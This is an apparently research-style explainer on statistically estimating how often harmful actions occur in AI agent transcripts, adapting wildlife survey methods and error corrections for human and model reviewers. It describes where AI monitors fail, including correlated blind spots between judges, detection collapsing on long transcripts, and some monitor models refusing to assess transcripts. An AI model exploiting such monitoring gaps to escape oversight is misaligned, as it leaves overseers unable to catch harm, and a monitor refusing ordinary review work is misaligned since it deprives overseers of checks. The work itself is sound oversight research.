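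A standard illustration is a survey of blue-winged teal, a duck, from *Efficiency of adaptive cluster sampling for estimating density of wintering waterfowl* (1995), which Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011) use in *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*. Only one of the ten plots in the initial sample triggered a search. That search added six plots that contained teal, bringing the final sample to 16. The surveyors also had to check the empty plots around the edge of this group, which do not count towards the 16.

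Smith, Villella and Lemarie tried the design at 24 sites on a West Virginia river (*Application of adaptive cluster sampling to low-density populations of freshwater mussels*, 2003). They found more mussels and more of the uncommon species, but their density estimates were no more precise. They advised against using the design routinely for mussels, partly because nobody knew how to tell in advance whether a population was rare and clustered enough for the design to help.

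*Comparison of Methods for Estimating Key Largo Woodrat Abundance* describes a survey of endangered woodrats in Florida. Trapping on 40 randomly chosen grids caught 11 animals, and follow-up trapping on 33 neighbouring grids caught another 22. The follow-up grids caught more than twice as many animals per grid, but the variance of the estimate was twice that of stratified random sampling.

Results for low-abundance plants depend on sample size. *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (de Souza, Gonçalves and Pereira, 2020) cites an earlier study that found the method viable for local populations of such plants. *Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy* (Salehi and Smith, 2021) simulated surveys on a real map of the Castle Hill buttercup, one of New Zealand's rarest plants, which grew in 49 of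 300 plots. The simulations tested a two-stage version of the method that keeps each search within one of 12 blocks.

| Plots visited, on average | Efficiency compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| 43 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 1.5 |
| 89 | 2.8 |
| 116 | 8.6 |

These figures are for plant counts and use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The large gains come from visiting nearly a third of the plots or more, which no team could do with a large transcript archive. On another map, which recorded only whether a species was present, the same design was 16–49% less efficient than ordinary two-stage sampling.

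The effort of travelling between plots, not just the number of plots, can change the comparison. Smith, Rogala and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of single and two-stage adaptive sampling designs*, found that adaptive designs for river mussels reached occupied plots more often and tended to reduce the distance between plots. For a transcript reviewer, the nearest equivalent of travel is learning what a new task is about.

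Missing a find also prevents the search around it. In simulations, Smith, Gray and colleagues (2010, *Effect of imperfect detectability on adaptive and conventional sampling*) found that the adaptive design lost much of its advantage in reaching occupied plots as surveyors overlooked more mussels. In the running example, a reviewer who draws a harmful segment but labels it harmless never looks for the other eleven transcripts.

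### Keeping the follow-up within budget

The team does not know in advance how many segments it will have to read. In the running example, follow-up on the large network means reading the 36 harmful segments, the 24 harmless ones next to them, and similar actions in every other run of the task. If each harmless run contains three such actions, the reserve of 1,000 covers a task that ran a little over 300 times. It would be far too small for a job that ran every hour for a month.

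If the team stops when the reserve runs out, it won't know the size of the network and can't calculate the network's inclusion probability. It could still report the cases it found and estimate prevalence from the initial sample alone. With yes/no labels, this loses almost no precision. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping networks small from the start by setting a demanding condition for follow-up and defining neighbours narrowly. For example, a team might follow up only severe harm.

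A team can also confine the search to fixed blocks. In the complete-allocation design that Brown and colleagues describe, the surveyor divides the area into blocks, samples a few plots in each, and surveys a whole block if any of its sampled plots contains a find. On the buttercup map, with three initial plots in each of 12 blocks, this meant surveying three blocks completely and visiting 102 plots in all. If each transcript is a block, a find leads to at most 199 further readings, so a reserve of 1,000 readings is enough for five finds. However, the search around a find never extends to other transcripts with the same cause.

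In Salehi and Smith's design, the surveyor samples plots at random within each block until a set number, such as three, are empty, and doesn't need to search the neighbours of a find. A block without plants takes only three visits, and blocks with many plants get more. One buttercup block took nine visits. To estimate the block's total, the surveyor leaves out the last plot, which is always empty when sampling has gone past the first three, and multiplies the average of the rest by the number of plots in the block. Here the other eight plots averaged 2.5 plants, so the estimate for the block's 25 plots was 62.5 plants.

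This design found 35% more occupied plots than conventional sampling of the same size. With presence-or-absence labels, it was 11–146% more efficient than ordinary two-stage sampling. But it would hardly help a team that samples segments within transcripts. In the running example, harmful segments make up only 1.5% of a harmful transcript, so the design would find about 1% more harmful segments than an ordinary sample.

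Searching around a find would suit whole transcripts grouped by task much better. Suppose 12 of a task's 20 runs are harmful, and the reviewer reads runs of each task until they have found two harmless ones. The reviewer would find an average of 2.7 harmful runs of this task, but would read only two runs of any task that has no harmful runs.

Mecatti, Sismanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential adaptive strategies for sampling rare clustered populations*, developed a design for tuberculosis surveys that a reviewer could apply to segments in their natural order. The reviewer reads each segment with a small probability but, after finding a harmful one, always reads the next and never goes back to the one before. The estimator remains unbiased because it weights each segment by the inverse of its chance of selection at the moment the reviewer reached it. If the initial rate is 0.45%, a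 harmful segment selected at random counts 222 times, and one read because the previous segment was harmful counts once.

One version of the design also lowers later units' chances of selection whenever it selects a unit and raises them whenever it skips one, which keeps the final sample closer to its planned size. In simulations with a prevalence of 0.5%, it found up to 1.3 to 1.45 times as many cases as the standard tuberculosis survey when cases were strongly clustered. Its estimate was still 20–25% less efficient, and the loss reached 60–75% when cases were not clustered.

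Another way to save readings is to use an auxiliary measure that is easier to obtain, such as a monitor's score. *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (Panahbehagh, Parvardeh and Mohammadi, 2018) takes the easier measurement on a large sample, then takes the harder one on an adaptively chosen part of that sample. It uses regression to adjust the final estimate based on the relationship between the two measurements.

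In simulations of a rare, clustered population, searching around a find helped when the expensive measurement cost ten times as much as the cheap one. When it cost only five times as much, searching around a find helped if the correlation between the two measurements was 0.89, but not if it was 0.52.

An agent monitor is likely to meet the condition on cost but not the one on correlation. In the running example, the correlation between scoring in the top 1% of segments and being harmful is only about 0.04, because nearly all the segments in that group are harmless. A monitor may be more useful for screening neighbours. After finding one false declaration, the team could have the monitor check every run of the task for similar forms and send only likely matches to the reviewer.

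### Starting from risk scores

The initial sample does not have to be uniform. In an example from *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Forest Inventories*, foresters choose the first trees with probability proportional to trunk area. If a tree has the rare characteristic, they also examine every tree within a fixed distance of it. In *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, Thompson (1989) starts with a stratified sample instead.

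A team can combine this with the monitor's two score groups. It reads 7,000 of the 20,000 top-scoring segments and 2,000 of the rest, and holds back 1,000 readings for follow-up. The search may cross from one group to the other. If a network has $a$ harmful segments in the top group and $b$ in the rest, its inclusion probability is

$$\pi = 1 - \frac{\binom{N_1-a}{n_1}}{\binom{N_1}{n_1}} \times \frac{\binom{N_2-b}{n_2}}{\binom{N_2}{n_2}}$$

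where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the two groups and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of initial readings in them.

Suppose the linked group, all from one task, contains eight of the 14 high-scoring harmful transcripts and four of the six low-scoring ones. The initial sample will then almost certainly include at least one transcript from this group, and the search will lead from the group's high-scoring transcripts to its four low-scoring ones.

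| Plan | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated harmful segments |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 top, 2,000 rest, no follow-up | 11 | 134 |
| 7,000 top, 2,000 rest, 1,000 for follow-up | 16 | 77 |

Here follow-up makes the estimate much more precise, even with yes/no labels. It cuts the weight of each harmful segment in the four low-scoring linked transcripts from 990 to about one, because the team is now almost certain to reach it. The values inside the network are still all the same, so the gain comes from evening out the chances of selection, which were unequal without follow-up.

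The team can expect to find about five networks, whereas a uniform start usually finds none, so the reserve allows fewer than 200 follow-up readings for each network. If the tasks ran often, the team should screen the similar actions with the monitor or set aside a larger reserve.

de Souza and colleagues propose a way to start without reliable scores. They select the first networks with equal weights on every plot, fit a statistical model to what they find, and then favour plots where the model predicts high counts. An oversight team could similarly rescore its archive after the first round. It would need to record the chances of selection in both rounds to be able to weight the finds.

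A risk-weighted start works well only if the monitor gives a high score to at least some cases of each kind. If all twelve linked transcripts scored low, the risk-weighted plan would have a 3.6% chance of finding any of them, compared with 15% for the uniform start with 9,000 readings.

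## How can a team estimate what its reviewers miss?

Every calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise each harmful segment they read. If they recognised it only 60% of the time, the 8,000/2,000 plan would find about eight harmful transcripts on average instead of 11. Its estimate of the number of harmful segments would average 36 instead of 60, and a larger sample would not correct this underestimate.

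The *detection probability*, $p$, is the chance that one review pass flags a harmful action in the material it covers. A harmful segment is counted only if the sample includes it and the reviewer recognises it, so the team should divide each find by $\pi_i p$, not just by the inclusion probability $\pi_i$. The sampling design determines $\pi_i$, but the team has to measure $p$. It can review the same transcripts more than once, or plant known harmful transcripts among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

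### Repeat visits

Ecologists have the same problem when an animal hides or stays quiet during a survey. In *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) proposed the *occupancy model*, which uses repeat visits to estimate both the share of sites where a species is present and how often surveyors detect it there. They tested it on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at 29 wetland sites in Maryland, three minutes at a time. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, but often missed them on one visit to a site where they heard them on another, so the model's estimate of the true share was higher, at 49%. The volunteers seldom missed spring peepers, a kind of frog. They heard peepers at 83% of the sites, and the model's estimate was 85%.

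The model's terms translate directly to transcripts.

| Wildlife survey | Transcript review |
|---|---|
| Site | Transcript |
| Visit | One separate review pass |
| Species present | Transcript contains a harmful action |
| Occupancy, $\psi$ | Share of transcripts that are harmful |
| Detection probability, $p$ | Chance that one pass flags a harmful transcript |

Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 1,000 transcripts. If neither ever flags a harmless transcript, there are three possible outcomes for each one.

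| Flagged by | Probability | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | $\psi p^2$ | 18 |
| One reviewer | $2\psi p(1-p)$ | 24 |
| Neither | $\psi(1-p)^2 + (1-\psi)$ | 958 |

The last probability has two parts because a transcript without flags may be harmful but missed, or simply harmless. Raising each probability to the power of its count and multiplying the results gives the likelihood, which measures how well a pair of values for $\psi$ and $p$ explains the data:

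$$L(\psi,p) \propto \left[\psi p^2\right]^{18}\left[2\psi p(1-p)\right]^{24}\left[\psi(1-p)^2 + 1-\psi\right]^{958}$$

The best estimates are the values that make $L$ largest. Karavarsamis and Huggins (2018), in *Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data I*, show that a team can find them in two steps, starting with detection:

1. The reviewers raised 60 flags in all, two for each of the 18 shared transcripts and one for each of the other 24. For 36 of those 60 flags, the other reviewer had flagged the same transcript. Detection is therefore 36/60, or 0.6.
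2. A harmful transcript escapes both reviewers with probability $0.4^2$, or 0.16, so together they catch 84% of harmful transcripts. They caught 42, so the estimated total is 42/0.84, or 50. Occupancy is 5%.

The raw count of 42 would have given a rate of 4.2%. The model estimates that eight harmful transcripts remain among the 958 without flags, but it doesn't identify them. The estimated total of 50 has a standard error of about five, so the true number could plausibly be from 42, the number already found, to about 59.

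The team can use the same figures to estimate how much reading a thorough search would take. In $K$ passes, reviewers catch a harmful transcript with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If $p$ is 0.6, they catch 93.6% of harmful transcripts in three passes and 97.4% in four, so the team needs four passes to reach 95%.

### Counting with two observers

The occupancy model comes from *capture-recapture*, a method for counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later takes a second catch. If 60% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the population. With $n_1$ animals in the first catch, $n_2$ in the second and $m$ in both, the estimated total is

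$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If each reviewer above flagged 30 transcripts, with 18 in common, the formula gives $30 \times 30/18$, or 50, the same answer as before. It also works when one reviewer is better than the other, whereas the simple occupancy model above uses the same $p$ for both.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives a real example from an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently checked 80 of its test conversations for defects. One flagged 15 and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. The first person therefore caught 89% of the conversations the second flagged, while the second caught 53% of those the first flagged. The formula gives a total of about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 that at least one person flagged.

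Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. Labels from a single reviewer are therefore a poor answer key, even when the reviewer is careful. The estimate of 17 depends on the two people making their mistakes independently.

### Which assumptions hold for transcripts?

Occupancy models assume that sites do not change between visits. This assumption holds better for finished transcripts, which stay the same, than for most wildlife. Frogs, for example, can leave a pond. The team needs to keep its definition of harm fixed, because if it broadens the definition between passes, a transcript can count as harmless in one pass and harmful in the next.

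The model also assumes that reviewers never flag a harmless transcript, which is rarely true and causes large errors when harm is rare.

Each pass must be independent of the others, so reviewers should not see earlier flags. Karavarsamis and Huggins analysed a survey of growling grass frogs. The estimated chance of detection was 0.78 using all visits, but 0.89 using only visits after the first detection at each site. They suggest that the chance of a first detection may have differed from the chance of later ones. Similarly, reviewers would probably look harder at a transcript if they knew a colleague had flagged it.

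Catching a harmful action in one transcript should not change the chance of catching one in another. A reviewer who has just caught one false court declaration will probably recognise the next one more easily. If one reviewer gets the twelve linked transcripts in the running example together, they may catch most of them or miss most of them, and the usual margin of error will be too narrow.

How the team assigns reviewers can also make detection vary between transcripts. If a careful reviewer reads one half of the sample twice and a careless reviewer reads the other half twice, detection will be higher in the careful reviewer's half. MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, advise rotating observers among sites and changing the order of visits.

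### Easy cases and hard cases

Even with good reviewer assignments, some harmful transcripts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that, of the 50 harmful transcripts, a reviewer has a 0.9 probability of detecting each of 25 easy ones and a 0.3 probability of detecting each of 25 hard ones. The average probability is still 0.6. The table shows what two independent reviewers would find on average.

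| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 20.25 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| Flagged by one | 4.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Flagged by neither | 0.25 | 12.25 | 12.5 |

The reviewers again raise 60 flags but agree on 45 of them, so the estimated detection rate is 0.75 instead of 0.6. The estimated total is then 40 harmful transcripts instead of 50, which implies that the reviewers caught 94% of them. The team believes it has missed two or three, but it has missed 12 or 13. Agreement is high because most of the flagged transcripts are easy cases, while nearly all the missed ones are hard.

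*On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* (Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen, 2022) proves that ignoring differences in detection leads to an underestimate of occupancy in large samples. *N_c-mixture occupancy model* (Huynh and Hwang, 2023) examines a common cause of these differences: some sites have more animals than others. If the same animals are present on every visit, crowded sites are consistently easier to detect than sparse ones. The paper shows that the underestimate grows as visits become more correlated and shrinks with more visits. Harmful segments in a transcript are also the same on every pass, so a transcript with twenty of them will be consistently easier to catch than a transcript with one.

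A team needs a third pass to detect this problem, because with only two, some values of $\psi$ and $p$ always fit the two counts of flagged transcripts exactly. In the example of easy and hard cases, three passes would flag about 19 transcripts three times, 11 twice and 12 once. The best-fitting model with a single detection probability predicts about 15, 19 and 8. The team could recognize the mixture of easy and hard cases from the shortage of transcripts flagged exactly twice.

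### Reviewers with the same blind spots

When the reviewers are language models, they may also miss the same cases because they resemble each other. This has the same effect on the counts as a mixture of easy and hard transcripts. Two reviewers would also produce the 22.5 shared finds above if every case were equally hard but their results had a correlation of 0.375.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify pairs of sentences, for instance by whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, rather than the 99.99% that independence would imply. Kohli calculated the *effective number* of judges with a formula based on the design effect:

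$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The correlation between leading models was about 0.4 whether or not they came from the same company, so using models from different companies did not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models were more likely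 to agree when both were wrong.

The next table applies error correlations from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues to the worked case, with 50 harmful transcripts and a detection probability of 0.6. The experiment used a different task, so the table's figures depend on the assumption that reviewers' misses would be as correlated as the errors in that experiment.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Flagged by at least one | Estimated total |
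|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 42 | 50 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 41 | 48 |
| Two judges from a group of small open-weight models | 0.21 | 40 | 44 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 35 | 36 |
| Two identical reviewers | 1 | 30 | 30 |

With two leading models, the team would find 35 harmful transcripts and estimate that it had missed about one, when it had actually missed 15. If the team ran the same model twice with the same instructions, the passes would probably agree even more, and their overlap would probably measure little beyond the model's consistency. Retraining the model is not enough to make the errors independent. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors still had a correlation of 0.36–0.39.

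To estimate misses, a team should choose reviewers that are likely to fail in different ways, such as a person and a model, or a leading model and a smaller one. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for the best three models. A team might prefer those three for a final verdict, but they would be worse for estimating what a review missed.

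Two reviewers usually miss some of the same harmful actions, so a capture-recapture estimate is likely a minimum if false alarms are not a problem.

### Length, task and detection

If the team knows what makes some cases harder, it can correct much of the bias. Suppose all the easy transcripts above are short and all the hard ones are long. Analysing the two groups separately gives 25 harmful transcripts in each, for the correct total of 50.

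More generally, the team can let detection depend on *covariates*, which are recorded features such as length, task, or the reviewer who made the pass. Doser, Finley and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling complex species-environment relationships through spatially-varying coefficient occupancy models*, use the standard logistic form:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x_i$$

Here $x_i$ might be the length of transcript $i$ in hundreds of segments, and the team estimates $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ from the data. If the detection probability is 0.9 at 100 segments and 0.3 at 400, the formula gives about 0.77 at 200 segments and 0.54 at 300. The formula can include several features at once, and a similar one can describe how occupancy varies.

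The team can then use a version of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator that Hwang and colleagues recommend. It counts each flagged transcript as 1 divided by its chance of receiving at least one flag. In the example, two passes catch 99% of the easy cases and 51% of the hard ones, so each flagged easy case counts about 1.01 times and each flagged hard case about 1.96 times. This estimator stays accurate in large samples even if the team is wrong about where harm is common, as long as the team's detection model is right. This helps because longer transcripts may be both harmful more often and harder to review, in which case a model that assumed equal prevalence at every length would tend to underestimate the total. Neither approach corrects for a source of difficulty that the team hasn't recorded.

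Transcript length is worth recording because it can greatly affect detection. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models from the 3.5 to 4.5 generations on transcripts of an agent making payments for a user. They created pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether the agent broke a rule, then lengthened them with unrelated emails and file searches. The models scored each transcript from 1 to 5 for suspicion. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score gap between harmful and harmless transcripts fell almost to zero beyond 50,000 tokens (word fragments). A 200-segment transcript would reach that length with only 250 tokens per segment.

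Much of the failure came from monitors giving high scores to long harmless transcripts. Some monitors also refused to assess certain transcripts. In one of the four categories of violation, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every transcript below 40,000 tokens and 87% of those above 50,000. A refusal has the same effect as a miss unless the team records it and sends the transcript to another reviewer.

It helped to have one model extract the relevant facts into a short list and another judge only that list. The gap beyond 50,000 tokens rose above 1.5 points for most categories, though the weakest model gained little on the more complex ones. The extraction instructions were different for each category, so they specified what kind of violation to look for. A team searching for unfamiliar harm would not have such specific instructions.

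Results from late 2026 suggest that the effect of session length varies between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), however, found that detection generally improved with length in a test with a specially trained version of Kimi K2.6. A team therefore has to measure detection with its own monitor and at the session lengths in its archive.

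### More transcripts or more passes?

When the aim is to find cases, reading new segments usually works better than rereading old ones. In the running example, where a reader detects a harmful segment with probability 0.6 and misses are independent, reading 8,000 different top-scoring segments finds about eight harmful transcripts. Reading 4,000 segments twice finds about six. The second reader catches some of the first reader's misses, but spends most of the time on segments that the first reader already labelled correctly.

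Estimating occupancy is different, because single passes cannot separate rare harm from poor detection. If reviewers flag 3% of transcripts in one pass, the true share might be 3% with perfect detection or 10% with a detection probability of 0.3. MacKenzie and Royle derived the variance of the estimate when $s$ sites receive $K$ visits each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\psi) = \frac{\psi}{s}\left[(1-\psi) + \frac{1-p^*}{p^* - Kp(1-p)^{K-1}}\right], \qquad p^* = 1-(1-p)^K$$

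The first term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the extra uncertainty from imperfect detection. The table gives their best number of visits for a fixed total, assuming every visit takes the same effort. The last column is the number of passes needed for a 95% chance of catching a harmful transcript.

| Detection per pass | Best number of passes, occupancy 10% | Best number of passes, occupancy 90% | Passes for 95% detection |
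|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 34 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For rare harm, the team should cover more transcripts with fewer passes over each, but at least two. Too few passes can make the estimate less precise when detection is poor. In an example from MacKenzie and Royle with 40% occupancy and a detection probability of 0.3, using 400 visits to visit 200 sites twice gives an occupancy estimate with a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for visiting 80 sites five times.

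MacKenzie and Royle recommend at least three passes in practice, although two are most efficient in theory at a detection probability of 0.6. In the worked case, a third pass reduces precision only slightly. With 2,000 transcript readings, the standard error of occupancy is 0.84 percentage points for 1,000 transcripts read twice and 0.89 for 667 read three times. The third pass lets the team check whether a single detection probability fits the data.

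Ending a transcript's review at the first flag works well for common species, but at 10% occupancy it usually makes the estimate slightly worse. It saves little reading because reviewers flag few transcripts, and it loses the later passes over those transcripts, which supply most of the information about detection.

That information comes only from harmful transcripts, which is a serious problem when harm is very rare. In simulations of 20 to 60 sites, MacKenzie and colleagues found that two visits were enough only if occupancy exceeded 70% and detection probability exceeded 0.3. A large archive can make up for lower occupancy because it contains more occupied sites, but the running example has just 20 harmful transcripts in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain two on average, and reading it twice would take 400,000 segment readings, 40 times the budget.

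Sampling by risk score helps somewhat. If the team reads 4,000 of the top-scoring segments twice, the sample will include about eight harmful ones, which gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers detect harm. That estimate may be too high for low-scoring segments, since harm that the monitor misses may also be harder for reviewers to recognise.

### Planted test cases

A team with too few harmful transcripts can make its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their synthetic attacks. If it mixes 100 of them into the review queue and reviewers flag 60, it can estimate a detection rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%. It then needs only one pass over the real transcripts to estimate how many are harmful. If that pass flags 30 real cases, the estimated total is 30/0.6, or 50.

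Planted cases can also expose shared blind spots, because the team knows the right answer even when every reviewer misses it. Suppose two models each catch 60% of the planted cases and each flag 30 real ones, 25 of which are the same. Capture-recapture then estimates 36 real cases in total, while dividing 30 by the 60% detection rate gives 50. The gap suggests that the models miss the same real cases, or that the planted cases are harder to catch than the real ones.

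The more common concern is that planted cases are too easy. Suppose reviewers find 30 harmful transcripts. If they catch 90% of planted cases but only 60% of real ones, the team will estimate that there are 33 harmful transcripts instead of 50. Planting more cases of the same kind will make the team more confident in the wrong estimate. The planted cases should therefore match real ones in length, task and subtlety, and the team should report detection rates separately for each kind of harm. Lightly altered copies of incidents the team has already found may look realistic, but they represent only the kinds of harm that someone noticed.

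A team also can't use planted cases to learn about problems that nobody thought to plant. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes an evaluation in biomedical machine learning in which human reviewers judged 31 proposed errors in 22 items. They confirmed 22 of the errors and raised 79 further concerns. Nobody checked those 79 in the same way, so they don't measure natural prevalence, but they suggest how much a planted list can leave out.

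The test should cover the whole review process, as GovAI's requests to companies imply. In the coffee-ordering study, the automated judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that people had identified (95% interval: 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, but people confirmed 23 defects. It did worst on problems visible only across several turns, such as an order that no longer matched what the customer had agreed to. The test conversations included many such situations, so detection might be better in ordinary use.

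The judge had noticed many of these problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and in 114 of those the notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the basket. The scoring form had no category for either, and the judge marked down "brand voice" in 113 of the 114. The final pass-or-fail check ignored these scores and looked only for crashes and a few predefined errors. A test of the model alone would have missed this fault. Zhang and colleagues also point out that no statistical correction can help when a check flags nothing, since zero flags divided by any detection rate is still zero.

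### Why rare harm is easier to miss

People flag fewer cases when they expect fewer, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. It appears in airport baggage screening and in radiology, and it may affect people who read hundreds of harmless transcripts in a row.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured the effect in people looking for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. In an earlier laboratory experiment that they reanalysed, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies the most common answer and most students were missing these cells.

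Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and people learned whether they had labelled those correctly. For some people, 20% of these known images showed cancerous cells, and for others 50% did. Individuals in the 20% group missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells, while those in the 50% group missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

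Planted cases can therefore change detection as well as measure it. If a team plants many harmful transcripts during a test and then stops, it should expect its reviewers to become less alert, so the measured detection rate applies only while the planting continues. At the experiment's ratio, continuing means reviewing one extra transcript for every two real ones.

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. Epping and colleagues then used the known images to learn a correction:

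$$\log\frac{f(q)}{1-f(q)} = \alpha\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \beta$$

where $q$ is the original probability and $f(q)$ is the corrected one. With known images at 20%, yes-or-no votes by groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Correcting each person's answers separately did not help, since it raised the individual miss rate to about 60% and left the group averages too low. Of the images with a group average of roughly 30–40% after that step, about three quarters were cancerous. When Epping and colleagues corrected the group averages as well, the groups missed only about 9% of the cancerous cells, with false alarms at around 3%.

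These experiments used images that people can judge at a glance, and even the rarest condition was 50 times as common as harmful transcripts in the running example. Nobody has shown how large the effect is for transcript review. But the arithmetic of voting applies to any material. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of harmful transcripts, a majority vote catches 35%. Following up every transcript that anyone flags catches 78%, but it also means following up every reviewer's false alarms.

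## How do false alarms distort a count of rare events?

Reviewers also flag harmless transcripts, and when harm is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a model judges all 10,000 transcripts in the running example, 20 of which are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 18 correct flags and about 100 false alarms. A team that counted all 118 flagged transcripts as harmful would report almost six times the true number.

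### Why false alarms matter more than misses

The judge's *recall*, $r$, is the share of harmful transcripts it flags. Its *false positive rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. If a share $\theta$ of the archive is harmful, the flagged share is

$$q = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

| Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 118 |
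| 50% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 90% | 2% | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 28 |

Cutting recall $r$ from 90% to 50% barely changes the count, while doubling the false positive rate $f$ nearly doubles it. The archive has 20 harmful transcripts and 499 times as many harmless ones, so misses can lower the count by at most 20, but false alarms can raise it by thousands. For the judge in the first row, false alarms outnumber misses whenever prevalence is below $f/(1-r+f)$, or about 9%.

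A 1% false positive rate per transcript is also harder to achieve when transcripts are long. If the judge labels each of the 200 segments separately and its errors are independent, it must raise no more than about one false alarm per 20,000 harmless segments to reach that rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team that knows both error rates can solve the equation for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

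Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. In the running example, $q$ is 0.01178, so the estimate is $(0.01178-0.01)/(0.9-0.01)$, or 0.002, which matches the true count of 20 transcripts.

The correction subtracts about 100 expected false alarms from 118 flags, so a small error in the expected number causes a proportionally much larger error in the roughly 18 flags that remain. In the next table, the team always assumes a false positive rate of 1%.

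| Real false positive rate | Total flags | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 98 | −2 |
| 0.9% | 108 | 9 |
| 1.0% | 118 | 20 |
| 1.2% | 138 | 42 |

Errors in the assumed recall distort the count much less than errors in the assumed false positive rate. Recall alone would lower the corrected count to 9 only if the real recall were 40% instead of the assumed 90%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same imbalance for a related estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. A small error in the assumed false positive rate causes $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed recall, or about 500 times as much here.

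Even if the team knew both rates exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance, and the corrected count would have a standard deviation of about 11.

### Measuring the error rates

In practice, the team has to estimate both rates from transcripts that a trusted reviewer has labelled. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) + \theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) + (1-\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{(r-f)^2}$$

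When $\theta$ is tiny, uncertainty about recall has little effect on the result of this formula. Estimating recall from 100 planted cases contributes less than one transcript to the standard deviation of the corrected count, while estimating the false positive rate from 1,000 harmless transcripts contributes about 35. Reducing that to five would take about 50,000 harmless transcripts, five times as many as the archive holds. The confidence interval should include this uncertainty as well as the sampling error in the flagged share, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges.

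The labelled transcripts should come from a probability sample of the archive, because error rates can vary with risk. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts involve passwords, and the judge wrongly flags 5.5% of these but only 0.5% of the rest, for an average of 1%. If the team measures the rate only on transcripts without passwords, it will find 0.5% and calculate a corrected count of 76. If it uses a convenient test set in which half the transcripts involve passwords, it will find 3% and calculate −209. The team can still oversample the password transcripts, as long as it weights each label by the inverse of that transcript's chance of selection.

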